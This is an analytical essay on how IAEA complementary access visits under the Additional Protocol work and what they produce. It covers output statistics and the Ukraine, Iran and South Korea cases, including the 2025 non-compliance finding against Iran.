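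In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia reached a civil nuclear cooperation agreement that would let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium and build reactors with American technology. It would not require an Additional Protocol. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA set to win more investigative powers into Saudi Arabia's nuclear program*, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in September that a protocol would be the "ideal setup". He added that Saudi Arabia was preparing to give inspectors extra powers over conversion (the step before enrichment), enrichment, and reprocessing, which can separate plutonium from spent fuel. He called these powers "very, very similar" to those in a protocol but gave no details. The IAEA and Saudi Arabia would set them out in a separate agreement and present it to the Board.

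The proposed arrangements, described in more detail in November, would allow inspections on as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Grossi called the inspection terms "very satisfactory" (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). American lawmakers had not approved the deal at that point.

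Two hours' notice would match the shortest standard notice for complementary access and could make a declared enrichment plant harder to misuse. These terms omit the access a protocol gives to places the state has not declared, where a government would be most likely to put a secret plant. If the final agreement keeps that limit, Saudi Arabia will accept visits at short notice, but inspectors will have access to far fewer places than complementary access allows.

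## What a visit produces: samples, answers and conclusions

The average complementary access in 2018 took less than two calendar-days in the field, but the IAEA typically needed almost five months to process an environmental sample and evaluate the result. A visit sometimes follows a question about a state's declarations, and its findings always feed into the IAEA's yearly evaluation of that state.

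### From a question to an answer

Questions arise when analysts compare a state's declarations with other information. In 2018, the IAEA received 2,613 declarations under Additional Protocols and acquired 936 commercial satellite images covering 48 states, up from 556 images of 32 states the year before. Governments also reported 130 unfulfilled procurement enquiries, which are failed attempts to buy nuclear-related products. Analysts used these and other data to write 114 reports on trade.

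When the IAEA has a question about a state's declarations, it normally writes to the government before asking for a visit, and a letter usually seems to be enough. It might ask about a building that appears in a satellite image but not in the state's description of a nuclear site, or about a company that the state has never mentioned and whose order a supplier turned down. Rockwood (2018), in *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States*, surveyed the safeguards authorities of 20 states and Euratom, which runs its own nuclear inspections in the EU. One state had received about 50 questions in the first year of its protocol. After the early years, most states received no more than four a year, and they reported very few visits to follow up a question. One respondent advised other governments that such letters "should not be viewed as an accusation".

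Most visits therefore start at a later step, when the IAEA picks a place to check that nothing undeclared is there. The steps after that are the same. Inspectors give notice, and officials from the host government usually go with them. Providing an escort can be awkward at remote places, and one state in Rockwood's survey arranged for a local official, such as a sheriff, to escort inspectors so that they could get in within 24 hours.

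The model protocol allows inspectors to do different things at different types of location. On a nuclear site, they can look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and apply seals. At a uranium mine or a store of exempted material, they can also count items and examine records of the material's quantity and origin. At a factory making centrifuge parts, they can check production and shipping records, which may show whether the factory made more parts than the state reported.

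A government can ask for "managed access", which limits what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets or sensitive technology. Rockwood describes an arrangement at a site with an enrichment plant, where inspectors and the operator first agree on the order of activities and the route. The operator can then cover or move sensitive items, but the inspectors must still be able to do what they came for.

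If inspectors take swipes, they send them to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, which distribute most of the work to partner laboratories in other countries. In bulk analysis, a laboratory measures the uranium and plutonium on the whole swipe. In particle analysis, it picks out individual grains and measures their isotopes. Particle analysis can reveal a few grains of enriched uranium on a dusty swipe that would be lost in an average over the whole sample.

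Analysts then compare the results with the state's declarations. Enriched uranium particles in a laboratory that has reported only natural uranium would raise a new question, although they could have an innocent source, such as contaminated second-hand equipment. In 2018 the median time from taking an environmental sample to the evaluation report was 143 days, down from 231 in 2012. That figure also covers samples from ordinary inspections, but it roughly indicates the wait after a complementary access.

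### What inspectors bring back

The table shows what complementary access produced in the three most recent years with published figures. The figures come from the IAEA reports for 2018 and 2019.

| Output | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary accesses | 140 | 183 | 149 |
| Environmental swipe samples | 158 | 150 | 175 |
| States where inspectors took swipes | 33 | 31 | 28 |
| Samples for other analysis | 23 | 13 | 14 |
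| Statements on activities carried out | 125 | 181 | 171 |
| Statements on questions or inconsistencies | 17 | 24 | 18 |
| Statements on conclusions drawn | 41 | 49 | 66 |

Inspectors rely on swipes far more during complementary access than in their other work. In 2018, complementary access made up about 6% of all visits but produced 36% of the swipe samples (150 of 420). Inspectors took about eight samples for every ten complementary accesses, compared with about one for every ten inspections and design information verifications. The difference makes sense because inspectors at a declared store mainly need to know whether the listed material is still there, which they can check by counting or weighing it. An apparently empty workshop has nothing to count, so traces on a surface may be the only physical evidence of past work.

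Inspectors made 43 more visits in 2018 than in 2017 but took eight fewer swipe samples. They went to nine more states but took swipes in two fewer. Many of the extra visits must have consisted of looking around, taking radiation readings or checking records. That may be enough, for example when inspectors want to know whether a closed plant still has its equipment. But physical evidence did not grow as much that year as the number of visits did.

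The "samples for other analysis" have a narrower use. Inspectors take them from mined uranium in the early stages of purification to check whether it is already pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. The state has to account for the uranium in full under its safeguards agreement only once it reaches that purity. The IAEA took 61 of these samples in 2018, 13 of them during complementary access.

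### Three kinds of statement

Article 10 of the model protocol requires the IAEA to tell a state three things, and the agency counts each kind of statement separately.

The statement on activities, under Article 10.a, does little more than record that the activities took place. The IAEA must send it within 60 days, usually before the laboratory results arrive, so it cannot normally include them.

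The Article 10.b statement on a question or inconsistency can take much longer, because its 30-day limit starts only when the IAEA has established the results. If those results depend on a swipe sample that takes the median 143 days, the state might wait nearly six months after the visit for the statement.

Under Article 10.c, the IAEA reports once a year on the conclusions it has drawn from its activities under the protocol.

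These figures do not show what the visits led to, so the 24 answers and 49 conclusions in 2018 cannot be read as the results of that year's 183 visits. In 2019, according to the IAEA, inspectors made 149 complementary accesses and the agency sent 171 statements on activities. Part of the mismatch is probably timing, since the statement on a December visit can go out the following February. Over the three years, the IAEA made 472 visits and sent 477 of these statements, so it seems to send about one per visit. But Article 10.a covers all activities under the protocol, including work on questions that did not involve a visit, so the close match could be partly luck.

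The statements on questions are even harder to link to visits, because the IAEA may settle one question entirely by letter and need several visits to settle another. The 24 statements in 2018 are the closest published figure to a count of answers, but readers cannot tell from them how many of the answers satisfied the agency. Some questions clearly stayed open, as the IAEA complained that several states had not done enough that year to help it clear up questions, including some about whether their declarations were correct and complete.

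The number of states the IAEA visits in a year is not a reliable guide to how many statements on conclusions it sends. It sent 41 statements in 2017, when it visited 42 states, and 49 in 2018, when it visited 51. Those figures would fit one yearly statement for each visited state quite well, but in 2019 the IAEA sent 66 statements and visited only 35 states. Delayed paperwork might account for some of that gap.

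### What ordinary visits turn up

The best public evidence about ordinary visits comes from the governments that receive them. In Rockwood's survey, most visits were to declared nuclear sites, and their main purpose was to confirm the absence of undeclared material and activities. Euratom reported that 86% of the complementary accesses in the EU states it covers were to sites, and that inspectors gave two hours' notice for 17% of those site visits. Among the 20 states, only one reported a request to enter a place it had not declared, and three reported visits to confirm that a closed facility was no longer usable.

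Governments mostly described problems with boundaries, history and records. Several had trouble deciding where a nuclear site ended and which buildings belonged in its description. The boundary determines where inspectors can use their broadest access rights. If a building is left off the plan, the IAEA cannot tell from the plan whether it is a cafeteria or a laboratory with shielded rooms. The states resolved most of these problems over time through technical visits, training and consultation with the agency.

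Old locations caused other difficulties. In one state, inspectors asked to see a place that had long been cleared of nuclear material and was now occupied by an unrelated business, whose managers worried about the interruption. In another, officials struggled to find the right place because some buildings had been demolished or put to new uses and nobody who remembered the work was available. Euratom added that the IAEA sometimes asked for historical information that no longer existed.

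Some states also had trouble tracing small amounts of nuclear material that they had exempted from safeguards years earlier, and respondents listed the return of such material to safeguards as a benefit of the protocol. Others had to track down uranium from mines that had closed long ago. One state had planned a nuclear weapons programme in the 1950s and 1960s, and its safeguards authority carried out its own historical survey, intending to attach the results to the state's first declaration. Five states learned of nuclear research on their territory that they had not known about or had not been following.

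Governments found much of this themselves while preparing their declarations, by searching research databases, writing to universities and interviewing retired staff. Rockwood asked about the effects of the protocol as a whole, so readers cannot tell from the answers which findings came from visits and which came from preparing declarations. Officials could have looked harder because they knew inspectors might check their declarations, but the survey did not test that.

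The sample also leans towards cooperative states. The IAEA had already drawn the broader conclusion for 16 of the 20, and governments were reporting on themselves. A state that had deliberately left something out of its declaration would have little reason to disclose it in a questionnaire. The survey is therefore good evidence of what routine visits are like in states with little to hide, but much weaker evidence about the visits that lead to serious disputes, such as those in Iran and South Korea.

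### Clearing a suspicion: Ukraine in 2022

Inspectors also produce a result when they investigate a suspicion and find nothing to support it. Most of these cases stay private. One that became public began with an accusation by another government.

In October 2022, Russia alleged that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a device that uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Ukraine denied this and asked the IAEA to send inspectors. They visited the Institute for Nuclear Research in Kyiv, the Eastern Mining and Processing Plant in Zhovti Vody, and the Pivdennyi machine-building plant in Dnipro. On 3 November, the IAEA announced that the inspectors had done everything they had planned and that it had found no indication of undeclared nuclear activities or material at the three locations. The inspectors also took environmental samples, but the agency announced this initial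 finding before it had the laboratory results.

This was much faster than the usual process. The inspectors knew from the accusation what to investigate and where to look, and the host government wanted them there, so the two sides didn't need a long exchange of letters.

The legal basis for the visits is less certain. Ukraine has had an Additional Protocol in force since January 2006, which would have allowed the IAEA to request complementary access. But Article 8 of the model protocol also lets a government ask the agency to carry out verification at a particular location, and the agency must then make every reasonable effort to do so. The visits fit Article 8 fairly well, because the IAEA announced them as verification activities at Ukraine's request, and it is unclear whether the agency counted them as complementary access. They show what a short-notice visit to a suspected location can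 achieve when the host agrees, but they are not good evidence of what happens when the host does not.

The finding also had limits. Safeguards cover nuclear material (uranium, plutonium and thorium), but a dirty bomb could use other radioactive substances, such as caesium-137 from medical or industrial equipment. Visits to three sites also could not rule out work at another. Still, inspectors had access to the sites and found nothing to support Russia's specific accusation. Without the inspections, other governments would have had to decide which of two countries at war to believe.

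Even with the visits, Ukraine did not receive the IAEA's broader conclusion, a clean finding for the country as a whole. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* lists it among the states without that conclusion, and it still had none for 2025. *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), by the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, credits fieldwork in Ukraine with allowing the IAEA to draw its narrower yearly conclusion, which covers only declared material.

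### How visits feed the broader conclusion

For most states, the result of a visit matters mainly as one piece of evidence in the yearly evaluation that can lead to the broader conclusion. Complementary access has a rather loose role in this evaluation, since neither the IAEA's 2018 wording nor its 2023 wording requires a visit. The 2018 wording included the phrase "as necessary". By 2023 the IAEA had dropped that phrase and wrote that it evaluates whether the state has submitted the required information and given access in line with its agreements, which puts more emphasis on the state's behaviour and less on what inspectors did.

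A state can wait years to receive the conclusion for the first time. The states in Rockwood's survey waited an average of three and a half years after their protocols entered into force, and the waits ranged from one year to ten. According to the IAEA, 75 of the 137 states with both agreements had the conclusion for 2024. They included Morocco for the first time, 13 years after its protocol entered into force. The United Arab Emirates, whose protocol dates from December 2010, had waited almost as long, and inspectors used complementary access there while the evaluation was still going on. In November 2026, Rasheed reported in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the country had received the conclusion for the fourth year in a row.

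The practical benefit is integrated safeguards, under which the IAEA uses evidence about undeclared places to reduce its work at declared ones. According to the JAEA, integrated safeguards applied in 71 of the 75 states for 2024. Spent reactor fuel, for example, is no use for a weapon without a reprocessing plant. If the IAEA is confident that a state has no hidden reprocessing plant, it can check the spent fuel less often, because stolen fuel would take longer to turn into weapons material.

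Thirteen of the 15 states under integrated safeguards in Rockwood's survey reported fewer routine visits, with reductions from just under 10% to almost 70%. Euratom's figures showed average reductions of 37% to 40% between 2004 and 2017 in most of the states it covered.

#### Does this reward finding nothing?

One objection is that the system relaxes its checks when inspectors have found nothing, which could mean either that the state has no hidden programme or that it has hidden one well. A state that hid its programme well would receive the same conclusion and the same reduction in inspections as an honest one. It would also have a reason to cooperate promptly with inspectors until it received that conclusion.

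The IAEA's conclusion depends on consistent evidence from many sources, so a state would have to fool the satellite and trade analysts as well as the inspectors. The agency reviews the conclusion every year and can withhold it, as it did for Libya in 2019. Inspectors also keep looking for undeclared work after the conclusion is reached, since most complementary access takes place under integrated safeguards.

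The reduction is also smaller than the objection suggests, at least in more recent years. Between 2014 and 2018, the number of facilities in places under integrated safeguards grew by 9%, but the time inspectors spent in the field there grew by 27%, from about 13.5 calendar-days per facility to 15.9. Some of the increase may come from which states joined the group, so it does not show that inspections became more frequent in any one country. The IAEA has also changed how it describes the benefit. In 2018 it wrote that it could reduce the intensity of inspections at declared facilities, and by 2023 it wrote that it optimised their frequency and intensity.

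These replies are most convincing for states where inspectors regularly use complementary access. They are less convincing for a state with several nuclear facilities and no such visits in a given year, because the finding about hidden work then rests mostly on ordinary inspections, earlier visits and analysis in Vienna. That evidence may well be enough for a country the IAEA has studied for decades. How much confidence the finding deserves depends on how likely those methods are to detect a hidden programme, which can't be judged from the number of visits or clean conclusions.

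## The visits that came closest to uncovering a hidden programme

In 2019 and 2020, IAEA inspectors used complementary access at three places Iran had never declared and found processed uranium at all three. In 2004, six months after its Additional Protocol entered into force, South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium. These cases are the strongest known evidence that complementary access can expose hidden nuclear work.

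Complementary access visits could help uncover a hidden programme in three ways. Inspectors could discover hidden work at a place nobody had pointed out to them. They could confirm a tip by finding physical evidence at a place they already suspected. Or the prospect of their arrival could prompt the government to confess. Discovery is the hardest, and it matters most when no informant, satellite image or leaked document has revealed the programme.

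### Iran, 2019 and 2020

#### Where the leads came from

The IAEA knew about Iran's past weapons work well before these visits. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003. But it had found no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material to that effort, and its Board of Governors closed the matter.

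In 2018, Israeli agents seized new evidence from a warehouse in Tehran, a large collection of documents about the weapons work that is usually called the nuclear archive. The IAEA has the whole archive, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). The three analysts favour tougher measures against Iran, but they give the fullest public account of what the IAEA concluded.

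In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave the United Nations the address of what he said was a secret Iranian nuclear warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. From early November, commercial satellite images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground there, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025). Inspectors took samples at the site in February 2019, about five months after Netanyahu's speech.

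The IAEA sent Iran its questions in 2019, and they eventually covered four locations: Turquzabad; Varamin, south-east of Tehran; a place near Abadeh that the IAEA calls Marivan; and Lavisan-Shian in Tehran. As the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Failure to Comply with IAEA Investigation Raises Concerns* recounts, the agency asked in January 2020 to sample two more of these locations and Iran was still refusing in June, but inspectors reached Varamin and Marivan that August.

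Each time, the inspectors already had an address and a fairly detailed idea of what Iran might have done there, so they didn't find any of these places by searching.

#### What the samples showed

Ordinary soil contains some uranium, so finding a trace of it proves little. But the particles at all three places were "anthropogenic", meaning that people had processed the uranium. Their isotopes, the different forms of uranium in each particle, also gave the IAEA some idea of the kind of processing.

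At Turquzabad, inspectors found processed natural uranium, low enriched uranium and slightly depleted uranium, which contains less of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium. The low enriched particles also contained uranium-236, which forms in reactors, so some of the uranium had probably passed through one. The IAEA concluded that shipping containers stored at Turquzabad had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both. It believes that workers dismantled some of the containers there in 2018 and moved others away intact, but it does not know where they went.

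The particles at Varamin were consistent with uranium conversion. The IAEA assesses that Varamin was a pilot plant where Iran processed uranium ore between 1999 and 2003 and made small amounts of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004, but inspectors could still collect particles there sixteen years later.

Inspectors found depleted uranium at Marivan. The IAEA's other information about the site was consistent with Iran having conducted explosive experiments there to test shielding for neutron detectors. Inspectors visited the outdoor test area and a group of support buildings but, according to Albright and colleagues, did not enter the control bunker, which Iran later demolished.

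Iran could call a photograph a forgery or a satellite image ambiguous, but it was harder to dismiss particles that the inspectors had collected themselves. The IAEA concluded from the samples that nuclear material had been present at undeclared places connected with the old weapons work, a link it had not been able to make in 2015.

One result also went beyond the leads. The IAEA thinks Iran converted natural uranium at Varamin, but that work cannot explain the enriched and depleted particles found at Turquzabad. Iran International reported that some of the Turquzabad uranium was enriched to as much as 19%, against 0.7% for natural uranium, and that the IAEA had "no assessment" of its source. These particles are the closest the Iranian visits came to a discovery, because they pointed to material that nobody had accounted for. But the IAEA has got no further with them, because second-hand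 equipment could have carried them into the country and, without the missing containers, the agency has little to compare them with.

#### Why inspectors did not return to Lavisan-Shian

The IAEA (2020) told its Board that it was asking about a disc of natural uranium metal that Iran might have had at Lavisan-Shian in 2002 or 2003. There were signs that someone had drilled the disc and treated the metal with hydrogen. Yet the agency decided that complementary access would have "no verification value" because Iran had cleared and levelled the site in 2003 and 2004.

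Inspectors had gone there once, on 28 June 2004, after Albright's institute published satellite images of the clearance. Albright and colleagues write that Iran had cleared the ground so thoroughly that environmental sampling was impossible, and that it refused access to the rubble it had hauled away. Iran replied, in a note that the IAEA circulated, that inspectors had taken soil and plant samples and found no contamination.

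If Iran is right that the 2004 samples from Lavisan-Shian were clean, the result would have been falsely reassuring, because the IAEA now assesses that Iran did process undeclared uranium metal there. Iran had also scraped the ground at Turquzabad and demolished buildings at Varamin, but traces survived at both sites. The most likely reason for the difference is that Iran removed more earth and rubble from Lavisan-Shian before inspectors arrived.

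In January 2022 the IAEA told Iran that it no longer regarded the Lavisan-Shian question as outstanding, because Iran was not providing information, the site had been levelled, and too much time had passed. It did not withdraw its assessment. The table compares the four locations.

| Location | Complementary access | Uranium found | What the IAEA believes happened there | Status of the IAEA's question before May 2025 |
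|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | February 2019 | Processed natural, low enriched and slightly depleted | Storage of nuclear material or contaminated equipment until 2018 | Open |
| Varamin | August 2020 | Processed, consistent with conversion | Pilot conversion plant, 1999–2003 | Open |
| Marivan | August 2020 | Depleted | Explosive tests in preparation for using neutron detectors | No longer outstanding since 2023 |
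| Lavisan-Shian | None | – | Drilling and chemical processing of uranium metal | No longer outstanding since January 2022 |

#### The May 2025 assessment

In November 2024 the Board asked for a full account of what the IAEA knew about undeclared material in Iran. The agency responded on 31 May 2025 with *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)*. In it, the IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin, with "other possible related locations", had been part of an undeclared structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had then kept material or equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. According to Albright and colleagues, this was the first time the agency had connected all four locations.

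The agency also described the weapons work more fully than before. It assessed that in 2003 workers at Lavisan-Shian had used uranium metal to make small neutron sources. In an implosion bomb, explosives squeeze the core, and such a source releases neutrons at the right moment to start the chain reaction. Iran had tested some of these sources with explosives in scaled-down implosion systems.

The IAEA also assessed that Iran had carried out four explosive tests at Marivan with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems. It believed Iran was planning a "cold test", in which engineers fire a complete device containing natural or depleted uranium instead of a weapons-grade core. It had no information on whether that test took place at Marivan.

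Iran closed the plant at Varamin in late 2003 or early 2004. It sorted the equipment by how contaminated it was and how much it would be needed again, then packed it into 13 containers, five of which it labelled essential. The IAEA believes that containers from Varamin later ended up at Turquzabad.

Inspectors found other evidence through ordinary accounting checks, without complementary access. In March 2022 they measured uranium that Iran was dissolving at a declared plant, and the amount did not match Iran's records. The uranium had come from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory, a declared research site in Tehran where Iran had secretly made uranium metal between 1995 and 2000. By May 2024 the IAEA had told Iran that some material from those experiments was missing and that measurement error could not explain the gap. The agency now thinks the metal used at Lavisan-Shian came from about 10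 kg of undeclared metal that the laboratory produced.

Public statements about the assessment list different sets of three places. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi named Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, where inspectors had found particles, and described them as part of the programme. The Board, citing the same assessment, named Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad as the places where Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The Board probably left out Marivan because the IAEA believes Iran only planned to use nuclear material there.

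The uranium particles in the samples from Varamin are good evidence that someone handled processed uranium there, and they are consistent with a conversion plant. But no swipe or soil sample could show that engineers fired a hemispherical implosion system at Marivan in 2003. The IAEA had to rely on documents, photographs and satellite images for that, so its confidence depends heavily on whether those are genuine.

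Albright and colleagues think the assessment was too cautious. They object that the IAEA left out most of the roughly 15 other major sites described in the archive, and that the word "structured" obscures work Iran continued on a smaller scale after 2003. The 2019 and 2020 visits do not settle the disagreement, because the particles cannot be dated precisely enough to show what Iran did after the programme formally ended.

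#### Iran's denial and the IAEA's answer

Iran says that it has declared all its nuclear material and activities. Its longest reply appears in the *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the IAEA circulated three days after the assessment. Its two main arguments are that the leads are worthless because Israel, its enemy, supplied them, and that saboteurs probably put the uranium where inspectors found it.

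Iran also gives an innocent explanation for each site. It says that Varamin was a sodium sulphate extraction plant that closed in 2004 because it was unprofitable. It describes Turquzabad as an industrial area with warehouses of detergents, food, tyres and scrap, where a tenant had tidied the ground before handing back the property. It says that the buildings at Marivan had been used for mine work, and that the explosions there were controlled blasts to dispose of old munitions. Iran argues that a single poor-quality satellite image cannot show that containers went from Varamin to Turquzabad, and it says that all the containers at Turquzabad were dismantled there.

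The objection to Israeli evidence has some force, because an intelligence service with a strong interest in the result may select what it hands over, even if every page is authentic, and outsiders cannot check how the IAEA tested the documents. The visits helped address this objection. If Israel had invented the story about Varamin, inspectors would have had no particular reason to find processed uranium on a site that supposedly made sodium sulphate. Iran also concedes in its note that the IAEA could not find traces of sodium sulphate there, although it argues that this does not disprove its account.

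Sabotage could in principle explain the particles, but someone would have had to plant uranium at both Varamin and Turquzabad, in forms that happened to fit the IAEA's other evidence about Varamin. In June 2025 Iran said that its security services had recently found new clues, and it offered to supply more information because the IAEA considered what Iran had already provided insufficient. Two years earlier Iran had said only that it had "exhausted all its efforts" to find where the particles came from.

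The IAEA has said Iran's answers are not technically credible. It also says Iran promised in 2023 to provide information about the dismantled Turquzabad containers but never did. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask. Iran could therefore have prepared its answers in advance, which weakens them as evidence.

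Between March and June 2023, Iran gave the IAEA a possible explanation for the depleted uranium particles at Marivan, and the agency stopped treating the matter as outstanding. The agency still held that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear-related work there. Albright and colleagues point out that "no longer outstanding" is a weaker phrase than "resolved". Even so, the closure makes Marivan the weakest of the three finds, because the particles may be unrelated to the explosive tests.

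#### The finding of non-compliance and the loss of access

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The vote was 19 to three, with 11 abstentions (AFP, *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. The Board based its finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). It said the IAEA could not tell whether the undeclared material had been used up, had been mixed with declared material, or was still outside safeguards. It put off deciding when to report to the United Nations Security Council.

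Over about five years, the visits of 2019 and 2020 led to one of the most serious findings the Board can make. They did not lead inspectors to the missing material or containers, and the programme the IAEA described had ended long before.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, the day after the vote, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors. In September 2025 it agreed procedures with Iran for resuming work, but Iran terminated the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June 2026 the Board adopted a resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), regretting that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance in the 12 months since the finding. Grossi told the Board the same week that Iran had not engaged with the agency on the issues in the May 2025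 assessment (IAEA, 2026).

By November 2026 inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). The agency could not verify Iran's estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had told it about in June 2025.

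Here the IAEA has plenty of leads but cannot follow them up. In February 2026, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), satellite images showed regular traffic at a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the complex. Iran replied that the tunnels had come under illegal military attack, and inspectors did not enter them.

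### Iran, 2003 to 2006

Iran also applied the protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, during an earlier and even more eventful investigation. The largest findings came before December 2003, so the discoveries of those years mostly cannot be credited to complementary access.

One of these visits was part of ordinary safeguards work. In 2003 inspectors took environmental samples at the enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had by then acknowledged, and found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the centrifuge parts were already contaminated when it imported them, and the IAEA later found that the evidence largely supported this explanation.

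Iran had no protocol at the time and had not declared the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran as a nuclear facility, but in August 2003 it eventually allowed a voluntary visit in which inspectors took samples. These also contained enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium in the workshop. That autumn it also disclosed other past experiments, including the separation of plutonium at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory. The IAEA's samples and questions helped bring out these admissions, but complementary access played no part.

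After Iran began applying the protocol, inspectors seem to have used complementary access mainly to check what Iran had already admitted, for example at workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran's best-known new admission of early 2004, about drawings for a more advanced centrifuge, came in reply to an IAEA enquiry. In 2005 Iran voluntarily allowed inspectors to visit parts of Parchin, a military complex. Environmental samples from the buildings they visited showed no nuclear material.

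Visits in this period are hard to classify legally, because Iran never brought the protocol into force and could describe all its cooperation as voluntary. For example, the 2004 visit to Lavisan-Shian took place while Iran was applying the protocol, but the IAEA later referred to it simply as "access". The visit did not reveal the uranium work that the agency now believes had taken place there.

### South Korea, 2004

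#### What the IAEA knew beforehand

Few people expected South Korea to have broken its safeguards agreement. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, most analysts assumed that the government and its scientists would follow the rules because of the advantages of a clean nuclear record.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes a lead the agency had been following since November 1997. Environmental samples from shielded rooms at a research reactor in Seoul had contained two particles of irradiated depleted uranium with plutonium, which did not fit anything South Korea had declared. Environmental sampling was still fairly new, so the agency treated the result with caution and waited until December 1999 to raise it. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work.

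The agency was also interested in a laser research centre in Daejeon, run by the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. Lasers tuned to the right colour can separate the isotopes of many elements, including uranium. The IAEA asked to visit the centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003. South Korea, whose protocol was not yet in force, refused both times.

#### What South Korea disclosed

The protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004. In March South Korea let inspectors into the laser centre but would not let them take environmental samples until it had submitted its first declaration. It continued to say that the laser programme used no nuclear material.

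South Korea abandoned that position on 23 August. According to IAEA (2004), the admission came during discussions about the country's first declarations. The government said it had learned in June that scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in experiments in 2000. By its account, about 14 scientists had taken part, and only the president of the institute had authorised the experiments.

The other secret work became known in different ways, as the table shows. The dates and amounts come from the IAEA's November 2004 report.

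| Work | When | Amount | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of natural uranium oxide, enriched very slightly, to 0.72% | South Korea answered an IAEA enquiry based on published information in October 2004 |
| Plutonium separation | April–May 1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in 2.5 kg of irradiated uranium | South Korea admitted it in March 2004, after environmental samples and IAEA questions |
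| Making uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg of natural uranium | South Korea described it during IAEA visits after the August disclosure |
| Laser enrichment | January–May 2000 | 3.5 kg of uranium metal used; 200 mg enriched, to 10.2% on average and up to 77% | South Korea disclosed it with its first declaration in August 2004 |

The amounts were far too small for a weapon. The IAEA uses 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a rough measure of what a first bomb might require, and the laser experiments produced less than a millionth of that. Scientists had separated only part of the plutonium, probably less than 40 mg. These were laboratory experiments, and the IAEA found no indication that they had continued. Still, they involved both of the main routes to weapons material, and the agency called South Korea's failure to report them "a matter of serious concern".

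#### What the visits added

An IAEA team arrived on 30 August, a week after the disclosure, and two more missions followed in September and November. Inspectors interviewed scientists, examined records, put seals on dismantled equipment and took samples. Their early results showed an average enrichment of about 10%, which matched South Korea's figure.

Inspectors also found that South Korea's August declaration had omitted some of its work on turning uranium into metal. The IAEA wrote that it learned of this work only through its verification activities. South Korea had dismantled the three laboratories capable of making the metal in 1994, so inspectors could not confirm how much they had produced. Samples of material that supposedly came from a former coal mine contained depleted uranium instead of the natural uranium that would have been expected.

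The metal work is the best example in either country of inspectors learning about an activity that a government had left out, although they were investigating a case that was already open. The IAEA calls these trips "verification missions" and does not say which stops were complementary access and which were inspections. The visits to companies that made laser components probably depended on the protocol, but inspectors already had the right to visit the research reactor.

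The Board ended its discussion on 26 November 2004 with an agreed statement by its chair, which IAEA (2004) reproduces. The Board shared the director general's concern but made no formal finding of non-compliance.

#### Did the prospect of visits cause the disclosure?

The prospect of visits did little to bring the plutonium experiment to light. The IAEA already had physical evidence from ordinary safeguards work, and further samples confirmed it in October 2003. The agency asked South Korea for an explanation that December, before the protocol was in force. South Korea answered on 31 March 2004, about six weeks after the protocol took effect. The new rules might have encouraged a franker answer, but the samples are enough to explain it.

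The case is stronger for the laser experiments. South Korea had twice refused visits while it was free to do so, and in March it prevented sampling on the grounds that it had not yet submitted its declaration. Once it did, it would lose that reason, and inspectors could have taken swipe samples in the laboratory where scientists had vaporised uranium and enriched some of it to 77%. If the government had left the experiments out of its first declaration, those samples could have proved the declaration false.

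But the duty to declare could have been enough to make an honest government report the experiments, even if no inspector had been coming. Officials had to ask the institute about its past research, and if they really learned of the experiments only in June 2004, they reported them within about two months. That would be similar to what happened to several governments in Rockwood's survey, which came across forgotten or unknown research while preparing their declarations.

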